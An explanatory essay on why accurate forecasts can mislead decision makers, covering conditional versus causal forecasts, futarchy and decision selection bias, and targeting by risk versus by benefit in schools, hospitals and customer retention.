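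SEC (2016), the American securities regulator's complaint against some of these traders, gives examples of how they used the announcements. In April 2013 the software company SolarWinds was about to report quarterly earnings of 30 cents a share, up from 23 cents a year earlier. A forecast that earnings would rise would have been right, but analysts had expected 39 cents. The traders therefore bet that the share price would fall, and it dropped by more than $7. In the same month, Edwards Lifesciences reported a 125% rise in earnings per share but lowered its forecast for the next quarter. The traders bet against that company too, and its shares fell by 22%.

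The traders weren't always right. In *Knowing the Future Isn’t That Helpful*, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine (2019) reports that the SEC alleged a 77% success rate for some of them. That probably overstates their accuracy, since Akey and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the SEC built its case on the trades most likely to persuade a court. Even a trader who is right 77% of the time can go broke by betting too much at once. Someone who staked everything on each of ten even-money bets would have only a 7% chance of winning them all.

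Chloe Xie (2020), in *The signal quality of earnings announcements*, studied which announcements the traders chose. According to her figures, which Levine reports, they traded on 1,029 of the 11,129 announcements available to them. With perfect predictions of the price reactions, they could have concentrated on the tenth of shares that rose most and the tenth that fell most. Only 31% of their trades were in those two groups, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. The shares they picked moved by an average of 5.15%, compared with an average of 11.3% in the two extreme groups.

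Their preference for shares that are easy to buy and sell in large amounts gave them another reason to avoid some of the biggest moves, though Xie allowed for this in her comparison. Their own trading also reduced the profit available. Akey and colleagues found that share prices absorbed about 15% of the earnings surprise before its release when the hackers had access to the announcement. For the cases in the SEC's filings, the figure was as high as 50%, according to the same researchers' lecture slides, *Price Revelation from Insider Trades* (2026).

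The traders' skill is also unclear. Xie describes them as sophisticated investors, including former hedge fund managers, while Akey and colleagues say that most were private investors from the hackers' families and social circles. If the second description is more accurate, professionals with the same announcements might have done better.

Whatever their training, the traders were good at choosing which news to ignore. They were 40% more likely to trade when a company's earnings and revenue surprised analysts in the same direction, and less likely to trade when analysts disagreed about what to expect. By skipping nine announcements in ten, they made large profits from news whose effects they could only partly predict. An energy minister who learns that the strait will close can't skip that event and wait for one whose effects are easier to predict.

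## Why a correct answer to "if A happens, will B?" can mislead

According to the third premise of the argument, correct forecasts of what will happen if the government releases its reserves needn't tell the energy minister what releasing them would achieve. The minister might ask for such forecasts because economists and traders often misjudge the effects of events they already know about. For example, the minister might ask how likely petrol is to cost more than 2.50 a litre if the government releases its reserves, and how likely if it keeps them. Both questions are about checkable events, and a good enough forecaster will answer them correctly.

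### What two separate forecasts leave open

The minister has to ask these questions directly, because separate forecasts of two events show very little about the link between them. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 50%. If A happens, B could be certain, impossible or anything in between, and the two forecasts would be the same.

The probability of B among the possible futures in which A happens, for whatever reason A happens, is a conditional forecast, written P(B | A). All that follows from the separate probabilities is

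max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(A) ≤ P(B | A) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) / P(A)

The possible range of P(B | A) can be narrower when one of the events is nearly certain. For example, if P(A) is 0.4 and P(B) is 0.9, P(B | A) can't be below 0.75. Knowing every outcome in advance doesn't help. If the forecaster is certain that the government won't release its reserves, P(A) is 0 and P(B | A) is undefined.

People sometimes estimate how A affects B from two probabilities that move together. In July 2026 a scandal raised the market probability that Graham Platner would drop out of the Democratic primary in Maine from 9% to 96%, and the Democrats' chance of winning the election rose from 54% to 63%. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) divides the 9-point rise by 0.87, the rise in the probability that he would leave, and concludes that Platner was lowering his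 party's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. This assumes that the scandal affected the election only by making him more likely to leave. That assumption is fairly safe when one probability jumps by 87 points in a day.

The same reasoning is riskier for the Strait of Hormuz. According to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?*, the strait's closure in 2026 raised the forecast chance of an American recession that year from about 25% to 35%, because oil prices spiked. But a war had also started, and wars can damage an economy in other ways, so the closure alone may account for only part of that increase.

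For many decisions, conditional probabilities are the wrong probabilities to use, even when they are accurate. Marginal Revolution, however, calls them "exactly what a decision maker needs" and prefers markets that estimate them directly.

### Seeing rationing and imposing it

Suppose that in half of all winters the government rations petrol and drivers queue at petrol stations, and in the other half neither happens. A forecaster who knows this knows the probability of every combination of the two events. But this pattern could arise because rationing causes the queues, because ministers ration petrol when they see queues, or because a fuel shortage causes both.

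Now a new minister decides to ration petrol every winter, whatever the circumstances. If rationing causes queues, there will be queues every winter. Under either of the other explanations, there will still be queues in half of all winters.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. The causal forecast, P(B | do(A)), is the probability of B if someone brings A about, with everything that led up to the choice unchanged. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) contrasts the outcome we would see if a variable happened to have some value with the outcome if we set it to that value. P(queues | rationing) is 1 under all the explanations, but P(queues | do(rationing)) is 1 under one of them and 0.5 under the others. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that calculating the causal forecast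 from the joint probabilities of A and B requires further assumptions about how A and B arise.

The minister needs both the forecaster's accurate probabilities and knowledge of what causes what. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that someone with correct causal assumptions but the wrong probabilities can still get a causal forecast wrong.

The adjustment formula combines the two. In the shortage explanation, the shortage is a confounder, something that makes both A and B more likely, so that they go together without one causing the other. If z runs over the possible states of the confounders, then

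P(B | A) = Σ_z P(B | A, z) P(z | A)

P(B | do(A)) = Σ_z P(B | A, z) P(z)

The second line is the adjustment formula, and it differs from the first only in its weights. A conditional forecast weights each state by how common it is in futures where A happens, while a causal forecast weights it by how common it is overall, because someone who imposes A does so whatever the state. The formula works only if z includes every confounder (anything that influences both A and B) and excludes anything that A changes. Probabilities alone can't show that z includes every confounder. A must also have some chance of happening in every state, or P(B | A, z) is undefined.

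### The pause that seemed to cause disasters

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example from AI policy. The company asked the language model Claude Opus 5 for the probability that AI would cause an event with more than $1 billion in damages. The answer was about 62% if the United States passed a law before the end of 2026 pausing the training of the most advanced AI, and about 8% if it didn't.

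In Opus 5's forecast, a pause had only a 1.5% chance of happening, and a government so opposed to one would almost certainly change its mind only after a shock that also made a disaster likely. FutureSearch thinks this is a well-reasoned answer to the wrong question. A policymaker could easily misread it to mean that the pause itself would make a disaster about eight times as likely.

A small model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose the probability of a shock is 0.02, and the probability of a pause is 0.5 after a shock and 0.005 otherwise. Without a pause, the probability of a disaster is 0.8 after a shock and 0.06 otherwise. A pause cuts both risks by a quarter, to 0.6 and 0.045.

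The total probability of a pause is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0149, close to Opus 5's estimate. Shocks are rare, but they account for 0.01 of the 0.0149, or about two thirds of the futures with a pause. The conditional forecast gives them that weight:

P(disaster | pause) = 0.67 × 0.6 + 0.33 × 0.045 ≈ 0.42

Someone who imposes a pause doesn't make a shock any more likely, so the causal forecast gives shocks their ordinary weight:

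P(disaster | do(pause)) = 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.045 ≈ 0.056

| Futures considered | Chance of a shock | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| A pause happens | 67% | 42% |
| No pause happens | 1% | 7% |
| Someone imposes a pause | 2% | 5.6% |
| Someone rules out a pause | 2% | 7.5% |

So a disaster is about six times as likely in futures with a pause, even though the pause always reduces the risk. The conditional forecast would be high whatever the pause did. It would be 56% if the pause had no effect and 61% if the pause made disasters a tenth more likely. A policymaker can't tell from a figure like Opus 5's whether a pause would help.

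A policymaker who can see whether a shock has happened can avoid this problem by asking for forecasts that take it into account. A pause lowers the risk from 6% to 4.5% before any shock, and from 80% to 60% after one. The original forecast misleads because the decision to pause would depend on whether a shock had happened, which nobody knew when the forecast was made.

FutureSearch now tells its AI to imagine advising the person who is about to decide. Researchers Alexander spoke to suggested another method, which is to forecast each combination of confounders separately and then combine the forecasts. Ten yes-or-no variables would give 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters but feasible for an AI. At least one company is trying something similar, though no studies show how well it works. The method also requires an AI that is good at conditional questions, and when the Forecasting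 Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

### Using markets to choose policies

The economist Robin Hanson has long proposed making decisions with conditional prediction markets. He calls this futarchy when governments do it. In one market, traders bet on how well the country will do if the government adopts a policy, and they get their money back if it doesn't. A second market works the same way, but for rejecting the policy. The government then chooses the option whose market has the better price.

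The blogger Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) that prices in conditional prediction markets, like any other correlation, don't establish causation. Traders may expect higher emissions if countries sign a climate treaty because rising emissions would frighten voters into demanding one. In a play-money market, the estimated chance of a nuclear launch in combat in 2022 was 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thinks traders were probably worried about escalation, but a declaration could also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and so more likely to take other risks.

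The objection dates back to at least 2002, when Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* listed "decision selection bias" among the potential problems. In 2015, *Prediction Markets are Confounded* described it using an imaginary market on whether electing Hillary Clinton would lead to a nuclear attack.

This kind of bias doesn't always lead to a bad decision. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* imagines an election in which the economy would grow by 5% under the Democrats and 2% under the Republicans. There is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the election, which would add 5 points to growth under either party and raise the Republicans' chance of winning from 50% to 90%. Growth is always 3 points higher under the Democrats, but because the Republicans are more likely to win if oil is found, the conditional forecasts are 5.3% for the Democrats and 3.9% for the Republicans. The gap between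 the forecasts is less than half the true difference, but they still rank the parties correctly.

*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) makes the general point that a badly biased estimate of an effect can still identify the best action. But if oil added 10 points instead of 5, the forecasts would be 5.6% for the Democrats and 5.75% for the Republicans, and voters who relied on them would choose the wrong party.

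### Putting the market in charge

Dynomight returned to the subject in 2025 with an example about Tesla in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Suppose traders think that Elon Musk is a slightly worse chief executive than his likely successor. They have also heard rumours that the chair, Robyn Denholm, hates him and might wreck the company to hurt him. If she fires him, the rumours are probably true, so traders expect a lower share price if he is fired than if he stays, even though replacing him would itself help. Betting on the share price six months after the decision ensures that a fall in that price didn't cause the firing, but the firing would still be evidence that Denholm might wreck the company.

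According to *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that market prices don't contain. Hanson proposes letting the market make the decision directly, or having decision makers trade in it to reveal what they know. He thinks the bias is rarely large enough to reverse the advice, but he bases this on diagrams of hypothetical cases rather than a record of real decisions.

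Dynomight argues that letting market prices decide which option is chosen doesn't solve the problem. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Traders bet on heads for each coin. When the market closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds the bets on the other one. Coin A is the better choice for anyone who wants heads and has to decide now. But if traders expect to learn the truth about coin B before the market closes, they will pay much more than 59 cents for a bet on it that pays $1, because they will get $1 if it always lands heads and their money back if it doesn't.

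Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, revealing the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. Traders at first bid coin B far above coin A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the prices were right by the close.

Dynomight responded to this result with a version that has no fixed closing date. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that everyone learns the truth about coin B. If coin B has the higher price until then, the fair price x of a bet on it, in dollars, satisfies

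x = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41x)

The first half of the equation covers the case where the market closes before the truth about coin B is revealed. The second half covers the case where the truth is revealed first, and traders then win $1 or get x back. Solving for x gives about 74 cents, so coin B would be flipped if the market closed early. With these numbers, that mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But by the same calculation, coin B's price would be higher than coin A's whenever coin B's chance of heads was above about 43%, so the mistake could lower the chance of heads by up to 17 points.

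In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the price of coin B is far too high in both versions. He replies that the distortion arises only when traders set the price, then information arrives, and then someone decides. Deciding by the market's closing price avoids this as long as the information arrives before the close. When nobody knows the date of the decision in advance, he would hold a new market just before each possible date to choose between coin A, coin B, and waiting. Traders would then use everything known at the time.

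Astral Codex Ten suggests another way to get the timing right. People could bet today on what the conditional prices will be the day before the election. By then everyone will know whether someone has struck oil, so the prices will reflect only the parties' effects. In the example, the expected prices for that day are 6.25% for the Democrats and 3.25% for the Republicans, which gives the correct gap of 3 points. This fails if voters act on something traders still don't know, such as their own improving finances.

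### When approval is a sign of good times

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that a market that decides policy can produce its own confounder. Its example is a proposal for an enormous bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that a country approves such a thing only when its economy is strong, they will treat approval as a sign of a strong economy and pay more for bets that depend on approval.

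Suppose, with invented numbers, that good and bad times are equally likely. National welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, and the statue lowers it by 2 in either case. If the statue is approved in 80% of good times and 20% of bad times, expected welfare is 88 given approval and 60 given rejection. The price is therefore 28 points higher for approval than for rejection, even though the statue always lowers welfare.

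Traders might not settle into this pattern. A commenter on Dynomight's 2025 essay argues that the distortion mainly affects options the market is unlikely to choose. Anyone who thinks a neglected option is better can bid it up at little risk, because the market refunds the bet unless the option wins. The neglected option's price might be wrong, but the best option could still have the highest price.

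There is little evidence either way. In the mid-2000s Ford ran an internal prediction market on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. Traders were much too optimistic about features trading at low and middling prices. They may have seen Ford's decision to test a feature as a sign that it was promising. But Ford later said that the market included features it had never shown to customers, and that it might have cancelled those bets instead of settling them at zero. The apparent optimism may therefore come partly from how the researchers recorded the results.

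### Letting chance decide

Changing the payouts can't fix a market that always cancels bets on options whose price is too low. Dynomight proves this by imagining two traders who agree about what will happen if the bets go ahead but disagree about the cases where the market cancels them. The traders hold different beliefs about the option but expect the same payout from any bet, so they have no reason to bid differently.

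Randomising solves this because every option has some chance of being tried. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision maker can do anything, including following the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets count and a coin flip decides. Since the coin flip doesn't depend on the economy or anyone's motives, the prices are causal forecasts. In the statue example they would be 73 for approval and 75 for rejection, and the difference is the true effect. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes a similar result, that always choosing the option with the best forecast can reward dishonest forecasts, while a rule with some randomness can reward honest ones.

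The bets have to count only when the coin makes the decision. If a coin decides 5% of the time but all bets count, the statue's advantage in the market falls only from 28 points to 26.5. Hanson's narrower proposal, to reject at random 5% of the changes that would otherwise be accepted, has the same weakness unless the bets on rejection count only after a random rejection.

The remaining difficulty is getting people to trade when their bets will probably be cancelled. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* suggests deciding at random 0.1% of the time and making the subsidy for traders 1,000 times larger to compensate. An organiser who would normally spend $10,000 could offer $10 million and buy insurance against having to pay it for not much more than $10,000. Another option is to open 1,000 markets and announce that bets will be cancelled in all but one, chosen at random, so traders can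 use the same money in all of them. Critics reply that traders may still prefer to put their money somewhere it earns interest.

Manipulation also costs less when bets are rarely settled. *Futarchy is parasitic* considers a bad contractor that bids up the price of its own proposal. If 1% of decisions are random and officials otherwise follow the highest price 80% of the time, the contractor can stake about 160 times the value of the contract and still expect to break even. Defenders answer that honest traders would take the contractor's money, especially with larger subsidies, but nobody has tested this. The post also claims that traders would go back to pricing in what approval reveals whenever officials use the prices, but that doesn't follow if bets count only when the decision is random.

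Many of the most important decisions can't be randomised. Dynomight hopes NATO won't decide at random whether to impose a no-fly zone, and an energy minister could hardly manage the national reserves that way. Randomising also requires the decision maker's cooperation, and a person worried that Apple might sue can't make Apple decide by flipping a coin.

### When the conditional forecast is the right one

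Someone preparing for an event they don't control may not need a causal forecast. A person preparing for a lawsuit from Apple wants to know how likely Apple is to win if it sues, and Apple's decision to sue is evidence about the strength of its case. Likewise, an American company deciding how much cash to hold after the Strait of Hormuz closes needs to know the chance of a recession given the closure. That estimate should include any damage from the war behind the closure, because the company will have to survive the recession whatever causes it. If the estimate left out the war's effects, the company would hold too little cash.

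An energy minister needs one kind of forecast to learn from other countries' decisions and another to make their own. If a well-informed neighbouring country suddenly rations petrol, the minister should raise the forecast of fuel prices at home, because the neighbour may know about a shortage that others have missed. But a minister deciding whether to ration petrol shouldn't treat their own decision as evidence of a shortage, since announcing rationing doesn't cut the fuel supply. The minister should instead ask for forecasts of what would happen with and without rationing, given everything the minister already knows.

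## Predicting who is at risk and predicting who can be helped

The energy minister chooses one policy for a whole country. Schools, hospitals and companies can't help everyone, so they face a similar choice about each person. Many forecast what will happen to each person and help those with the worst prospects. By 2015, for example, more than half of American public schools had some kind of system for predicting which students would drop out. These forecasts can be quite accurate, but the people at the highest risk aren't always the ones whose risk is easiest to reduce.

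### Different rankings of the same people

Let p₀ be a student's probability of dropping out without extra help, and p₁ the probability with it. The benefit of helping is p₀ − p₁, and a risk forecast supplies only p₀. Suppose a school counsellor has time for two of these four students (the numbers are invented):

| Student | Risk without help | Risk with help | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
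| Ben | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Carla | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Dan | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

If the counsellor helps Ana and Ben, who are at the highest risk, the expected number of dropouts falls by 0.07, the smallest reduction for any pair. Helping Carla and Dan would reduce it by 0.30, and helping two students chosen at random would reduce it by about 0.19 on average. Ana may be harder to help because she has already taken a full-time job, while Carla may be failing one course and need a tutor.

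A perfect event forecaster could improve on these probabilities by ruling out students who would graduate anyway, since they have nothing to gain. The counsellor would then know exactly who would drop out without help, but not which of them would stay if someone helped.

Whether the rankings agree depends on how the help works. If it removes the same fraction k of everyone's risk, the benefit is k × p₀, and the people at the highest risk gain the most. But suppose instead that it changes everyone's log-odds, log(p₀/(1 − p₀)), by the same small amount β. The benefit is then approximately

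β × p₀(1 − p₀)

which is largest for people at 50% and close to zero for people who are almost certain to drop out or almost certain not to. Someone at 90% gains nine times as much as someone at 10% in the first case, and exactly as much in the second. The risks alone can't show which case applies.

### The asthma patients who looked safe

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe what went wrong. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen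 patient who died than to one who survived.)

Another system in the project, which produced readable rules, correctly learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. They died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have sent these patients home without the intensive care that had kept their death rate low.

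The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They chose logistic regression for use with patients instead, because they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it by hand. The asthma patients avoided harm only because a less accurate model happened to reveal the problem.

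An accurate forecast of who will die can reverse the order in which patients should be prioritized for admission. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an asthma patient has a 5% risk of dying in intensive care and a 25% risk at home, while another patient has a 10% risk on an ordinary ward and a 12% risk at home. A model trained on hospital records will correctly rate the second patient as twice as likely to die, but admission lowers the asthma patient's risk by 20 points and the other patient's by only 2. A perfect forecaster who predicted that the asthma patient would survive would also be right, as long as the hospital kept admitting such patients.

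Newer methods don't remove the problem. Caruana and colleagues trained several models on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom had died. The most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.857, again associated asthma with a lower risk of death, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients with the latter two conditions also got earlier or more aggressive care. The model shows each factor's contribution as a graph, so a doctor can delete or redraw any graph that looks wrong.

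Making such a model more accurate on hospital records can strengthen the misleading pattern. In his slides *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models* (Caruana 2022), Caruana points out that a model scores better on the test data if it predicts that asthma lowers the risk. He considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers, but not for treatment decisions until someone repairs it. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who get the usual care, just as the company saving cash for a closure of the strait wants a forecast that includes the effects of the war.

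A doctor needs to know how risky it would be to treat an asthma patient at home, but the records contain few such cases. Randomly sending some asthma patients home would supply the missing evidence but would usually be unethical.

### Customers who were likely to leave

Many companies try to keep customers by predicting who will leave and sending those people an offer. In *Retention Futility* (2018), Ascarza argued that companies should instead choose the customers most likely to respond to the offer, whatever their risk of leaving.

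Ascarza used data from two field experiments. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up their accounts. She compared customers who got the gift or offer with those who didn't to estimate how strongly different kinds of customers responded. She then calculated how many customers would have left if the companies had chosen whom to target by estimated response, and how many if they had chosen by risk of leaving.

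Choosing customers by response rather than by risk reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award*. In some cases, sending the offer to the customers most likely to leave increased the number who left. *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* (Grewal, 2019) explains that these comparisons are simulations based on the experiments. Neither company ran the competing policies side by side.

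A randomised experiment by Ascarza, Raghuram Iyengar and Martin Schleicher gives more direct evidence that an offer can drive customers away. It covered 65,000 mobile phone users in South America, according to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*. The company encouraged some of them to switch to the plan that would cost them least. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports that 10% of these customers left within three months, compared with 6% of those who got no recommendation. The message may have prompted people to compare prices elsewhere. Even with a perfect list of the customers who were about to leave, the company couldn't have known that its offer would lead more customers to leave.

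### Reminders for students

College students in the United States must renew their applications for federal financial aid every year, and many miss the deadline. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) analysed two randomised trials of text and email reminders at community colleges in New York, with more than 53,000 students altogether. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

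The researchers then asked whom the colleges should remind if they could contact only half of the students. They used data from the 2017 trial, in which a random half of 25,167 students got reminders. Random assignment allowed them to estimate the result of any rule for choosing students.

| Who gets a reminder | Share applying by the deadline | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% | None |
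| The half least likely to apply | About 38.5% | Less than a third |
| A random half | About 40% | Half |
| The half with the largest effects, estimated directly | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects, estimated from their chance of applying | About 42% | About 75% |
| Everyone | About 43% | All |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need them most worked less well than choosing students at random. Athey and colleagues think students unlikely to apply were also hard to persuade, while the reminders worked for those already close to applying. Some students had dropped out before the reminders arrived, and the reminders had less effect on them.

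The best result in the table nevertheless came from combining a risk forecast with the trial data. The direct method, called a causal forest, repeatedly splits students into groups that responded differently to the reminders. The better method first predicts each student's chance of applying without a reminder, then uses the trial to estimate a single change in log-odds that a reminder makes for every student. As in the formula p₀(1 − p₀), the estimated effect is largest for students with a middling chance of applying.

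The simpler method's lead over the causal forest is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 67% to 84% and 60% to 77% of the possible gain respectively. The choice between them mattered little here, because reminders are cheap and don't seem to have discouraged anyone, so the colleges could have sent them to every student.

### Wisconsin's early warning system

In 2012 Wisconsin's education department launched a system that predicted whether each middle school student would finish high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about the student and the school to sort students into low, moderate and high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues checked the predictions for about 215,000 students.

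The system ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. But its predicted probabilities of graduation were too low, especially for White students. Among groups with an actual graduation rate of 80%, the predictions were about 35% for White students and near 60% for other students. A school that ranked students by these predictions would therefore have placed White students at higher risk than others whose actual risk was the same.

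To find out whether a high-risk label helped students, the researchers compared students just above and just below the cut-off. These students were almost identical, but the department advised schools to attend first to those labelled high risk. The label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6).

This isn't evidence that the system failed. An effect of 5 points would be large, about equal to the gap in graduation rates between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. The estimate is imprecise because only 1,888 students were close enough to the cut-off to be included. It also provides little information about students far below the cut-off, who may have been easier or harder to help. But after nearly a decade of accurate predictions, nobody could show that they had increased the number of graduates.

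One reason may be that schools didn't know what to do with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on them and didn't systematically record what help students received, so we can't tell whether the help was ineffective or never arrived. Randomised trials elsewhere have also been disappointing. Perdomo and colleagues describe one with 73 schools, about half of which adopted an early warning system. After a year, slightly fewer of their students were chronically absent, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades.

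The researchers also tested a cruder forecast that used only information about schools and districts. The 11% of students it rated most at risk had a graduation rate of 68%, compared with 61% for the 11% chosen with individual data as well. The individual data made the forecast more accurate, but if a programme raises any struggling student's chance of graduating by 5 points, it will produce the same number of extra graduates in either group.

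That conclusion depends on the programme working equally well in both groups, which the study couldn't test. The cruder forecast also misses struggling students in successful schools. But it points to things a state can do for a whole school, such as making classes smaller or improving buildings. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it was "much more actionable". Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts, so finding the students who need help isn't difficult. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is a shortage of programmes that reliably change students' lives.

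### When risk is a good enough guide

Organisations still have good reason to rank people by risk. A person's risk cannot fall below zero, so p₀ is an upper limit on the benefit. If most people have a risk below 1% and a few have a risk of 30%, a treatment that works moderately well for the few will help each of them far more than it could help anyone else. This limit matters little in the four-student example because all the risks there are high enough.

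Risks are also much easier to estimate than effects. If 40% of a group of 1,000 students will miss a deadline, an estimate of that risk has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. To estimate the effect of a reminder, a researcher splits the group in half and compares the halves, which doubles the standard error to about 3.1 points. The difference between the effects in two such groups has a standard error of about 4.4 points. If the effects differ by 5 points, the researcher could easily get their order wrong, while a difference of 20 points in risk would be obvious. Researchers can also estimate risks from old records, without an experiment.

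Ranking people by risk can sometimes work better than ranking them by estimated benefit, even when benefit is what matters. Athey and colleagues cite work by Carlos Fernández-Loría and Foster Provost that found this when estimates of effects were noisy. In Athey and colleagues' own simulations, estimating effects directly worked best when people's responses varied greatly. With less variation or fewer students, predicting risk and converting it into an effect with a simple formula worked better.

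Risk is therefore a reasonable guide to whom to treat when a treatment removes a similar share of everyone's risk, or when most people have almost no risk to begin with. It is a poor guide when the treatment can't help the people at highest risk, as with the reminders, or when offering it can do harm. Relying on it is dangerous when the records already include the effects of a treatment that someone is thinking of withdrawing. A small trial can often show which of these applies, even if it is too small to estimate the effect on each kind of person.

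Some programmes also have a goal other than the largest total benefit. A college might choose to help one student with poor prospects instead of two who would probably manage alone. That choice depends on u, the value of each result, which a forecast cannot determine. But the college still needs to know whether its help works for the student with poor prospects.

### Better forecasts or more help

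An organisation that already has a fairly good forecast can spend its next dollar on improving it or on helping more people. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two with a ratio, the gain from a small increase in the number of people helped divided by the gain from a small improvement in the forecast. In his simplest model, where benefits follow a normal distribution, the ratio is

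γ / α

where α is the share of people the organisation can help and γ² is the share of the variation in benefits that the forecast explains. If the forecast explains 4% of the variation, γ is 0.2. If there is room for 2% of the population, the ratio is 10, so expanding the programme is the better investment unless it costs more than ten times as much as improving the forecast.

When a programme helps most people, helping two of them usually does more good than searching carefully for the one who would gain most. Perdomo limits this result to such programmes, for example vaccination or tutoring. It doesn't apply to invasive medical tests that could harm many of the people who have them. He also assumes that the forecast predicts each person's benefit. This assumption makes prediction look more useful, because most real systems predict only risk.

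Sometimes the aim is to find the people in the greatest need. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, call prediction "a first and last-mile effort" in such cases. A small improvement in a forecast helps most when the forecast explains almost none of the variation, or when it is nearly perfect and there is just enough capacity for everyone in need. Most real systems fall between these extremes, where a small increase in capacity usually helps find more of the people in need than an equally small increase in the share of variation the forecast explains.

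The researchers tested this on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15% of the periods of unemployment lasted more than a year, Germany's legal definition of long-term unemployment. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for forecasts of this kind. If employment offices reviewed the 10% of cases with the longest predicted unemployment, they would find 28% of the long-term cases. Reviewing 25% would find 56%, and reviewing about 40% would find three quarters. A much simpler model, which fits on a single sheet of paper, found only 1 to 8% fewer.

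These comparisons are between small improvements, and a perfect forecast would be a very large one. If the offices could review 10% of cases, it would find two thirds of the long-term unemployed, compared with 28% for the existing model. If they could review 15%, it would find all of them. To find two thirds with the existing model, the offices would have to review roughly a third of all cases, so a perfect forecaster could save them a great deal of work. But this measure covers only how many of the long-term unemployed the offices find, not whether the offices' training courses help anyone get a job sooner.

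## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a perfect forecaster tells an employment office that a jobseeker will be out of work for more than a year. If the office then finds the person a job within a month, the forecast was wrong. A forecaster who foresaw that response would have predicted a quick return to work, but the office might then have done nothing, leaving the person unemployed for longer.

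Sometimes even a perfect forecaster cannot give a true answer. An owner asks an all-knowing adviser whether her company will fail this year. If she hears yes, she will restructure it and it will survive. If she hears no, she will carry on as before and it will fail. Neither answer is true, because whether the company fails depends on what she decides after hearing the answer.

### Asking about what the choice can't change

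Decision analysts avoid the puzzle by limiting what the forecaster can be asked. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, David Heckerman and Ross Shachter give the rule that nobody, not even Howard's clairvoyant, can observe something before a decision that could change it. The owner may ask what interest rates will be, because her company is too small to affect them, but she may not ask whether the company will fail.

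She can, however, ask how the company's fate depends on what she does. That dependence is the same whichever option she picks. With two options and two possible results, there are four kinds of company (the probabilities are invented):

| Kind of company | If she carries on | If she restructures | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuable | Fails | Survives | 40% |
| Safe | Survives | Survives | 30% |
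| Doomed | Fails | Fails | 20% |
| Fragile | Survives | Fails | 10% |

Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) uses a table like this for smoking and lung cancer and calls the unknown row a "mapping variable". A decision problem is in canonical form when the choice and variables like this one together determine every result that the decision can affect. The idea extends a method Howard developed for calculating the value of information.

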